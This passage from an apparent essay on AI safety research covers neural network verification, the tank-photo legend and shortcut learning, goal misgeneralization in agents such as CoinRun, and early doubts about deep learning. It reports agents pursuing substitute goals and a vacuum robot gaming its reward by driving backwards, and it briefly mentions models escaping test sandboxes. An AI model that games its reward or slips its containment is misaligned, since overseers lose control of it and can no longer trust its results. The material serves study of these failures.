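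The looseness becomes a problem if the engineer needs *y* to stay at or above 0.7. The network meets this requirement, but the interval from 0.6 to 1.4 doesn't prove it. One remedy is to split the range of *x*₂. The same steps give 0.7 to 1.3 both for *x*₂ between −0.1 and 0 and for *x*₂ between 0 and 0.1, which completes the proof. Splitting the range into four pieces would raise the lower bound to 0.75. Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of ranges, so that *x*₂ cancels and the bound is exact. In a large network, though, many units may be either on or off, so no single formula covers them, and small errors build up from layer to layer. The best tools combine formulas with splitting.

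Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella used intervals in this way in 2009. In MIRI's *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, Tacchella explains that they replaced the network with an interval version and used a solver to check whether its output could leave the permitted range. If it couldn't, the real network's output couldn't either. If it could, they ran the offending inputs through the real network to see whether it failed too. If the alarm turned out to be false, like the 0.6 above, they made the intervals finer and tried again. In principle this can go on forever, though Tacchella says they could often finish in a reasonable number of rounds. They could also retrain the network on the inputs that had raised alarms.

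This would show whether the network's output stayed within its limits and, if not, where it went outside them. Tacchella didn't claim that it explained the network, and it wouldn't show a user which neuron carried out which rule. Engineers could therefore have the guarantee Nusser wanted, although Whitby's complaint still applied.

### Adversarial examples and the first useful proofs

Pulina and Tacchella studied networks with a single hidden layer, and tools of that period could verify networks with at most about 20 hidden units. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues gave researchers a strong reason to want proofs for larger networks when they described adversarial examples. These are inputs altered so slightly that a person may see no difference, but a network misclassifies them.

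Some arithmetic helps explain why ordinary testing misses them. A unit might add up the 150,528 colour values in a photograph 224 pixels square, each on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If every value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and the changes go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.015. If an attacker instead raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one by the same amount, the total moves by 5.9, nearly 400 times as far. The attacker can use backpropagation to find which way to change each value, just as developers use it to find which way to change each weight. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

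*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines robustness in a way that a computer can check. A network is locally robust at an input **x**, within a distance δ, if it gives the same label to every input whose values each differ from those of **x** by at most δ. Proving this rules out every adversarial example within that distance, including those no attacker has thought of.

Katz and colleagues worked on networks designed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and wanted to replace it with 45 neural networks that would fit in three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

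A program could check such a network by considering every combination of units being on or off, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a large class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. That result concerns the worst case, and Reluplex tries to avoid most of the guessing. It starts with a standard method for solving linear inequalities and lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it looks for a solution. It guesses whether a unit is on or off only after repeated repairs have failed. After guessing for about a tenth of the units, it often didn't need to guess the rest.

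| What Katz and colleagues tried to prove | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; time ran out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
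| If the aircraft are far apart vertically, the advice is never a strong turn | Time ran out | – |
| If they are far apart vertically and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | False; Reluplex found a counterexample | 11 hours |

In simulations, the developers had seen signs of the fault in the last row, and they planned to retrain the network. Katz and colleagues also tested robustness around five inputs. Around one of them, Reluplex found an adversarial example within a distance of 0.05 and proved that none existed within 0.025.

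Reluplex refuted the claim that only exhaustive search could prove anything about a network. However, it used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but said they could not guarantee it had never affected a result.

### What the tools can do in 2026

Since 2020 researchers have compared their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved the required property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The aircraft networks are still among the problems, but the time limit for each is now about two minutes. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 problems solved. Two researchers at Stony Brook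 University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

A score of 94 per cent covers only the competition's problems, not all the questions engineers might ask. Entrants propose many of the problems themselves and choose which ones count in the main track. A deliberately simple program, entered to show how hard the problems were, settled 46 per cent of them. Some problems stay hard however good the tools become. One set consists of logic puzzles that a researcher has turned into small networks, so a tool can verify each network only by solving its puzzle.

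The largest of the networks, an image classifier, has 138 million weights, and some of the 18 questions about it involve changing only a single pixel. One set of problems covers vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Its two networks have at most 76,000 weights each. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and the two networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

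Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained image classifiers this way. One classified about 84 per cent of test pictures correctly. For 66 per cent of the pictures, the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the classifier's answer was right and would stay right if each colour value changed by up to two steps out of 255. For a similar classifier trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

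The verifiers themselves have bugs. In the 2026 competition, one tool gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and its developer attributed this partly to a last-minute error. Another tool gave 94 such answers, and the winner gave one. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. They also include networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, to catch tools that declare a faulty network safe. In the longer term, they want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

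Language models are much further from verification. The competition's one set of language problems comes from researchers concerned about chatbots that deny being machines or give harmful medical advice. They used an existing language model to turn each sentence into numbers, then trained a small network with 128 hidden units to sort the sentences into two classes. The tools verify the small network on a box of inputs drawn around several rewordings of a sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model that supplies the numbers, and another rewording might fall outside the box.

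*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes checks of whether GPT-2's next word stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change very slightly. The checks covered the whole of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. At a distance of 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of the 50 prompts. With a smaller safety margin it certified 54 per cent, but some of those certificates were wrong. The researchers chose the larger margin because it removed the errors they could find, so its certificates rely partly on testing. They also probably don't cover any other wording of the prompt, because the changes are so small.

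Agarwal and colleagues propose instead to approximate a transformer with a weighted automaton, an older and simpler kind of model that computer scientists already have methods for checking. Their conversion handles a one-layer transformer. It avoids exhaustive search over long texts, but it still requires an exhaustive search over short ones, running the transformer on every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, and beginnings and endings of at most two fragments each, there are about six billion billion combinations.

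*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most defences for language models, including training on human feedback, still have no provable guarantees, but it predicts that researchers will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of weights. That seems plausible, given how much the tools have improved since the days of networks with 20 hidden units, but someone would first have to decide which properties to verify.

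### Nobody can write down "does no harm"

A verifier needs a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Writing one can be difficult even for a network with five inputs. Katz and colleagues also tested whether the aircraft networks ever rated "clear of conflict" as the worst possible advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found that 35 networks did. The researchers investigated and judged this acceptable, because the networks had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. The specification had been wrong, although the people who wrote it understood the system well and were describing a simple situation.

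Researchers have mostly not tried to verify that image classifiers label pictures correctly. Doing so would require a formula that is true of all pictures of cats and no others, and nobody can write one, which is why people train networks to recognise cats. Researchers check robustness as a substitute, but it requires only that the label stay the same for pictures close to a given one, so a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust.

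"Does no harm" is much harder to specify than "is a cat". A language model takes in text and produces text, so a specification would have to separate harmful texts from harmless ones. But whether "take two more tablets" is harmful depends on the tablets and the patient, neither of which is in the text. Developers could train a second network to judge harm, then prove that the first never produces anything the second rejects. The proof would be valid, but people would still have to rely on test results to trust the second network's judgments.

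In a 1993 passage that MIRI quotes, John Fox, who worked on the safety of medical AI, wrote that the soundness of a formally designed system "can only be as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions" in which people will use it. Every real system is open to some degree, because unpredictable things happen around it. Fox was writing about formal methods in general, so replacing a neural network with readable rules wouldn't solve this problem.

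Verification can improve AI safety even with a partial specification, because it can rule out a particular disaster. If engineers prove that a controller never turns an aircraft towards another one nearby, they have removed one cause of collisions, even though nobody has defined good flying. Specifications are hardest to write for general-purpose systems, because people can't list the disasters in advance.

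### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 a group of researchers proposed an approach they called guaranteed safe AI. The group included David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex. They argued that testing will never be enough for AI systems with great autonomy or in critical roles, and that developers should aim for quantitative guarantees. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is right. The guarantee need not be absolute and could, for example, limit the probability of a certain harm.

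Engineers already have most of this for some machines. One problem Ladner and colleagues describe involves a network that predicts how to run an electricity grid. Physics supplies much of the world model, since the power reaching each junction must equal the power leaving it. The specification limits how far the network's answers may break that rule or overload lines and generators. Existing tools can act as the verifier. A network that passed would be safer to use than one that had only performed well on past data.

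Another problem from the competition is to prove that a network keeps a small drone stable. To make this manageable, the designers replaced the equations for the drone's motion with a second neural network trained to approximate them. The proof therefore depends on how accurate this world model is. If the approximation is poor in some situation, a real drone could go out of control there even if the proof is correct.

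Critics think this gap can't be closed for the dangers people fear most. Andrew Dickson argued on LessWrong in 2024 that proofs apply to models, and that nobody has models of biology or society detailed enough to support proofs about them. Supporters can answer that a world model doesn't have to be complete if it allows for wide ranges of uncertainty, as interval arithmetic does, and the AI refuses any action it can't prove safe within them. This rule might make a power grid slightly less efficient. A general assistant that followed it would probably refuse almost everything, because almost any advice might harm someone. Its developers would also be competing with companies that imposed no such rule.

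Tacchella told MIRI that he doubted we would see strongly autonomous robots until somebody could show convincingly that they were harmless. He also predicted that companies would not soon deliver parcels in driverless cars, because he thought ethics, cost, legal liability and technical difficulty would all hold them back. Companies have since put driverless taxis on public roads without a proof that the networks inside them drive safely. They rely on road tests, simulation and backup systems, the kind of evidence that Tacchella thought insufficient.

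He also suggested a more modest design that is less open to these objections. Alongside other checks, engineers would give the robot a small monitor that makes sure certain safety conditions hold while it runs. The monitor could be simple enough to verify even if the robot's main network is not. Guaranteed safe AI can work in much the same way. An untrusted AI proposes a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification, and a small trusted program checks the proof. Nobody then has to verify a network with billions of weights, but people still have to supply the specification and the world model.

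### The proofs that AI wrote in 2026

Computer scientists already use AI in this way to verify ordinary software. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, expected the change. In *Prediction* (2025), he argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs even if they make things up, because the proof checker rejects anything invalid and the model has to try again. The checker is small and itself verified, so nobody has to trust the model.

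In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem published a large example of software verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are shared code that programmers use to build other programs. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to try to make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 of these tests that, within a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, the program can't crash on any input under 64 megabytes. Testing every such input would be impossible, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

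These proofs are about the libraries and don't show anything about Claude's weights or what Claude will do when someone gives it a task. The libraries are easier to verify than the model that wrote the proofs because programmers built the libraries from parts with definite jobs, so a proof can deal with one part at a time, and because people can write down "does not crash" as a specification.

Even for ordinary software, specifications are becoming the main difficulty. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's toolkits into formal languages. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of corrections for real faults. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, welcome the result but point out that finding faults doesn't establish that the code is correct. Somebody still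 has to choose what to prove and which assumptions to make, and as AI makes proofs easier to produce, those choices become a larger part of the work.

Verified software could still make AI safer. Developers test models inside sandboxes, which are programs meant to keep a model away from the rest of the computer. Proofs could rule out some of the bugs that might let a model out, but they would not limit what it does with the passwords, email accounts and internet connections that people give it on purpose.

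## The tank story and networks that learn the wrong thing

Programmers and teachers have long used a story about tanks to warn people against trusting a neural network just because it passes its tests. In a typical version, which Fraser (1998) told on a web page, the Pentagon wanted a computer in the 1980s that could spot enemy tanks hiding behind trees. Researchers took 100 photographs of trees with tanks behind them and 100 of trees alone. They locked half of each set in a vault and trained a network on the rest until it got every photograph right. It then got every photograph from the vault right too. The Pentagon was pleased but a little suspicious, and ordered a new set of photographs, on which the network's answers were random. Eventually somebody noticed that the network had learned to recognise the weather, because all the original photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and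 all those without came from a sunny one.

Fraser wrote that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrated how hard it is to understand any trained network with more than a few dozen neurons. Others drew different lessons, and the story could lead readers either to fear neural networks or to dismiss them. A 1994 chemistry review told it as a reminder that bad data gives bad results, and a 2012 book about God and the mind used it to argue that training a network is mindless.

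### The search for a source

Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), looked for the original research and found only people repeating the story. The essayist Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, gathered versions from 1992 to 2017 and found that almost every detail varies. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the work takes place in the 1960s, the 1980s or during the Gulf War. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 about pigeons. In a Rice University lecture from 2002, the network controls unmanned tanks, which do nothing on sunny days and fire wildly on hazy ones. Blay Whitby, who called the story an urban myth in a 2012 book, tells a version in which a photographer took the tank pictures in the morning and the others after lunch, so the network learned the angle of the shadows.

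The earliest printed version in the collection is in a 1992 article by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, and Stuart Dreyfus. In their version, the tanks stood in sunshine, the opposite of Fraser's. The article introduces the story as a "legend". Kaufman noticed that Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word in a book the same year but left out the word "legend", so the book presents the story as fact. Neither version gives a source.

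Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, seemed better informed when he told the story on video in 2011. He first described a friend's network that could distinguish Bach's chorales from students' work, and said he himself had noticed that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to tell them apart. In his tank story, someone had developed two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures was darker. But he didn't say who had done the tank research, or where or when.

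In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky in an email that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about training a network to detect tanks. At the end he said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim, but he didn't tell Yudkowsky that anyone had tested this.

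Gwern thinks the talk may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would have made a rumour about it hard to answer. The project's researchers had considered a way to avoid this mistake. An earlier report describes a processing step that compares the brightness of each point in a photograph with that of the points around it. If a point has a brightness of 5 and its neighbours average 3, the difference is 2. If the whole picture becomes brighter by 4, the figures are 9 and 7, and the difference is still 2.

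Gwern concludes that the story probably never happened, and that people turned Fredkin's question into a finding as they retold it. This account of the origin is partly guesswork, because it relies on a fifty-year-old memory and nothing shows that Fredkin was responding to Kanal and Randall. The conclusion that the story probably never happened is more convincing. Secrecy could explain a missing report, but in decades of retelling nobody seems to have come forward as a member of the team.

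### How Yudkowsky used the story

In August 2008, Yudkowsky told the tank story in *Magical Categories*, adding that it "might or might not be fact". He was arguing with Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that developers train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky had objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would certainly not be fooled by those.

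Yudkowsky answered that being able to tell two things apart doesn't determine which of them counts as a smile, because any set of training examples fits more than one concept. Suppose photographs differ in only three ways: they show a tank or not, the sky is cloudy or sunny, and the trees are leafy or bare. That makes eight kinds of photograph. If every photograph with a tank is cloudy and every photograph without one is sunny, the training set contains only four of the eight kinds. A rule could put each of the four missing kinds in either category without contradicting any example, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules fit the training set perfectly. One of them is "tank" and another is "cloudy". The photographs in the vault don't help, because they are of the same four kinds. One photograph of a tank in sunshine would rule out "cloudy" and seven other rules.

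How a network learns determines which of the sixteen it ends up with. It can pass every test its makers have thought of and still have learned something other than what they intended. Yudkowsky expected this to be especially dangerous with Hibbard's AI, because the AI would seem to work while it was weak and could get smiles only by pleasing people. He also objected that even an AI that classified smiles exactly as Hibbard would might force people's faces into permanent smiles. In that case the AI would have learned the concept correctly, and Hibbard's mistake would be choosing smiles as the goal.

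### Networks that really took shortcuts

The legend describes a real problem. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) as a rule that works on new data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data of a different kind. To demonstrate one, they trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when position no longer indicated the shape. It had learned to classify the pictures by position, though it could have used shape or the number of white pixels.

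Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found something similar in medicine. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent of those from a network in Indiana. The researchers scored each neural network by the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1.

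A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A program could score 0.861 on the first test without examining the lungs, by ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one. This works because about 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80 per cent of those without it came from the NIH. If ties count as half, the program's score is roughly the average of those two figures.

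The network could easily have learned to do this. When Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own, so covering the token wouldn't have solved the problem. The researchers then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5 per cent had pneumonia overall. They changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

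| Pneumonia rate in the training set | Score at the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on familiar hospitals, but it did no better in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Still, the gap between the two columns is too large to be chance in the two uneven sets and almost disappears in the even one.

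This is less extreme than the tank story. The original network did well above chance in Indiana, and it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. Geirhos and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they say that it made reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all". Developers can also remove some shortcuts. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes training a model to ignore whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, which improved its predictions at outside hospitals.

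A more popular example is the network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a flaw that Ribeiro and colleagues created on purpose for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They chose 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from one of Google's networks. It answered "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background. The researchers wanted to know whether people would notice. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing its answers. After the researchers also showed them which parts of each picture had influenced it, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. Gwern found a 2017 article that retold this as a case of a network that had learned the wrong thing by accident. The experiment is good evidence that explanations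 help people catch a bad model, but it doesn't show how often networks learn the wrong thing when nobody has chosen the data to make them do so.

Thomas Dietterich's story about classifying insects, which Gwern quotes, is an example of a real accident. His team photographed 54 classes of insect in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of what it was using showed that it relied on the bubbles instead of the insects.

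Gwern nevertheless doubts that biased data is a particularly common or serious problem. Developers usually start with a network already trained on a huge variety of pictures, and they brighten, darken and crop the new ones at random, which makes overall brightness a less useful clue. In a 2011 experiment, a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent on another collection of pictures, a large drop but not a total failure. Geirhos and colleagues, however, argue that shortcuts rarely disappear just because a dataset is larger. The X-ray study supports them on this point, since its network had also first been trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs.

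The readable rules described earlier, which would have sent pneumonia patients with asthma home, had the same fault. So none of this shows that Fraser was right to blame the fault on networks being unreadable.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A classifier that takes a shortcut gives wrong answers, but a system that acts can use its skills to do the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

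They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal. The reward was correct, but in the training levels the agent could get the coin by always going right, much as the network in the story could identify the photographs of tanks by looking for clouds.

Counting coins could easily hide the failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

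The word "goal" here describes behaviour, and there may be no single goal inside the system. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of their agent that estimates how well the game is going gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. But when they let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right in all 114 trials. So one part of the system favoured the wall while another favoured moving right, and neither favoured the coin.

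Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but developers have to know what to vary. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, and nothing in its training had made shape matter more than colour.

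*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned the wrong goal, though nobody had designed the example to produce this effect. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert program. When researchers replaced the expert with a program that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that program, even though its inputs included the mounting penalties, and did far worse than if it had moved at random. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which did little harm to its score. Shah and colleagues admit that they designed many of their other examples to produce the effect, so those examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

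*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a way to prevent it. Regret is the difference between an agent's score and the best possible score. Suppose one training level in 1,000 has its coin in a side passage. An agent that always runs right earns 10 points in each of the other 999 levels and none in that one, for an average of 9.99, so training for a high average puts little pressure on it to change. Its regret in that one level is 10, the highest possible, so training to reduce the worst regret will concentrate there. This can only work if such a level is available in training. The paper also finds that agents that failed at the intended goal were mostly still competent but pursuing a substitute.

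Developers would also like to know in advance which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in more than 100 different ways and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. This is much closer to the systematic evidence Shah and colleagues had asked for, although it still comes from agents in artificial environments.

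### Biased data or the wrong goal?

Gwern wants people who worry about AI to stop telling the tank story, because it makes neural networks sound like toys whose mistakes are easy to spot and distracts from the more serious problem of systems that pursue the wrong goal. Gwern argues that a system with biased data is still trying to do the right task, and its mistakes become new examples to learn from. If the reward is wrong, better data won't help, and a better learning algorithm will make the problem worse by making the system better at the wrong task. One of Gwern's examples is a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumpers. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back.

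The coin experiment doesn't fit this division. The reward was right and the data were biased, as in the tank story, but the agent learned to do the wrong task well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that better planning could make such an agent's failure worse, which is what Gwern fears from a wrong reward. Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as one kind of robustness failure, a category that also includes classifiers that rely on accidental clues. Biased data can therefore lead a system to pursue the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can also occur together, and Yudkowsky's objections to Hibbard's plan covered both.

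Gwern is right that the two failures need different remedies. More varied levels largely fixed the coin agent, but more varied rooms wouldn't have fixed the vacuum cleaner, because driving backwards earned it the most reward. The coin agent's failure is also easier to detect, because its score falls when someone moves the coin, while the vacuum cleaner's score stays high.

Gwern's claim that mistakes from biased data tend to correct themselves is less reassuring for systems that act. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees in a simulated world where trees grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was still bad at chopping, chopping faster was always better. Once it became good, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In other runs, they set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero,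 and the agent still cut down every tree, which left it nothing to learn from.

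## Explanations of why deep learning works, and doubts that it would

For decades, many researchers doubted that deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) would work. They had theories about why it would fail and, once it succeeded, about why it worked. Several of these theories turned out to be wrong, or true only of the small networks that people had tried.

### Getting stuck in a local minimum

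Training uses backpropagation to make many small changes to a network's weights, each of which should lower the loss. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Researchers feared that training would get stuck in a bad local minimum, where every small change raises the loss even though a very different set of weights would be much better. In the same way, a walker who only goes downhill can get stuck in a hollow halfway up a mountain.

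Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, nearly passed over backpropagation for this reason. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, quotes him recalling that, since the method was bound to get stuck, "it wasn't really worth investigating". He tried it in the 1980s only after the kind of network he preferred kept failing in practice. His first test had eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, and the network had to switch on the output that matched the input. The weights looked nothing like the tidy code he expected, so he decided the method wasn't much good, but then he checked the error and found it was zero.

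The fear of bad local minima came partly from experience. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) recall that the networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s were small and trained unreliably, which helped push researchers towards simpler methods whose loss has no bad local minima. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun wrote in 2007, as quoted on a Simon Fraser University course page, that training often seemed to get trapped in poor minima or on plateaus, especially in narrow networks. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow and Vinyals (2014) say this fear led researchers to invent elaborate remedies, such as first training a network on unlabelled data.

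Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that people had relied on geometric intuition from low-dimensional spaces. At a local minimum, the loss has to curve upwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a flat spot would be a minimum half the time with one weight, about once in 1,000 times with ten, and about once in 10³⁰ times with 100. Real directions aren't independent, and more of them curve upwards as the loss gets lower. So a flat spot with a high loss almost always has a way down, and the minima that exist tend to be nearly as good as the best one.

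A flat spot that curves up in some directions and down in others is a saddle point, and it can easily pass for a minimum. Take a loss of

5*x*² − *y*²

and start at *x* = 1, *y* = 0.001. If each step is 0.01 times the slope, *x* shrinks by 10 per cent per step and *y* grows by 2 per cent. The loss falls from 5 to almost zero in about 40 steps. At step 200 it is still within 0.003 of zero, and anyone watching would probably conclude that training had finished. By step 349 it has dropped below −1.

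Dauphin and colleagues saw something similar in a real network with seven hidden layers, which learned to compress and rebuild pictures of handwritten digits. Ordinary training stalled at an error of 1.0. When they switched to a method designed to leave saddle points quickly, the error fell to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69. Ordinary training had been stuck on a plateau that it was too slow to leave, even though there was a way down.

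Network size also affects whether training ends in a poor minimum. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with between 25 and 500 hidden units, each from a different random start. The small networks often ended in poor minima, while the large ones reached similar results wherever they started. The researchers also offered a mathematical explanation based on the physics of magnets, but acknowledged that it needed "a number of possibly unrealistic assumptions". In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in *Deep Learning*, a review for the journal Nature, that "poor local minima are rarely a problem with large networks". Two of the three had described the worry about poor minima in 2007.

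Bad minima do exist. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, constructed datasets that produce them, and *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) proves that they can occur in networks of any depth. Training can stall even with a single ReLU unit. If the unit multiplies a message's number of links by −1, it outputs zero for every message, and would still do so if the weight changed slightly. The gradient is therefore zero, so backpropagation leaves the weight unchanged. In a large network, other units can usually compensate.

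Researchers now think that many minima that appear separate are connected. *Model Merging* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers found continuous paths between the weights of trained networks, with low loss all along the path, though no theorem guarantees such paths in every deep network.

### More weights than training examples

Statisticians had a different reason to expect failure. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten points, even if some were measured wrongly, and may swing wildly between them. Statisticians therefore expected a network with more weights than training examples to overfit, meaning that it would memorise the examples and do badly on new ones.

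Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how far networks can memorise. They trained networks on a standard set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and lorries, both with the true labels and with labels chosen at random. Random labels are unrelated to the pictures, so a network can get them right only by memorising them. The results below are for networks trained without random cropping of the pictures or penalties on large weights, two common safeguards against overfitting.

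| Network | Weights | Labels | Correct on training pictures | Correct on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 1,649,402 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Image network | 1,649,402 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

The image network had about 33 weights for each training picture and could memorise all 50,000 random labels, so people who thought large networks could memorise their training data were right. But when trained on true labels, the same network also got most new pictures right. Both safeguards together raised its score only to 89.05 per cent, so they weren't the main reason for its success. The number of weights wasn't the main reason either, since the plain network had slightly more and scored 33 points lower.

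In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described how the old warning and the new results fit together, in a pattern they called double descent:

```
error on new cases

 high |                      *
      |  *                  * *
      |   *                *   *
      |    *              *     *
      |      *          *         *
      |         *  *  *              *
  low |                                  *  *  *  *
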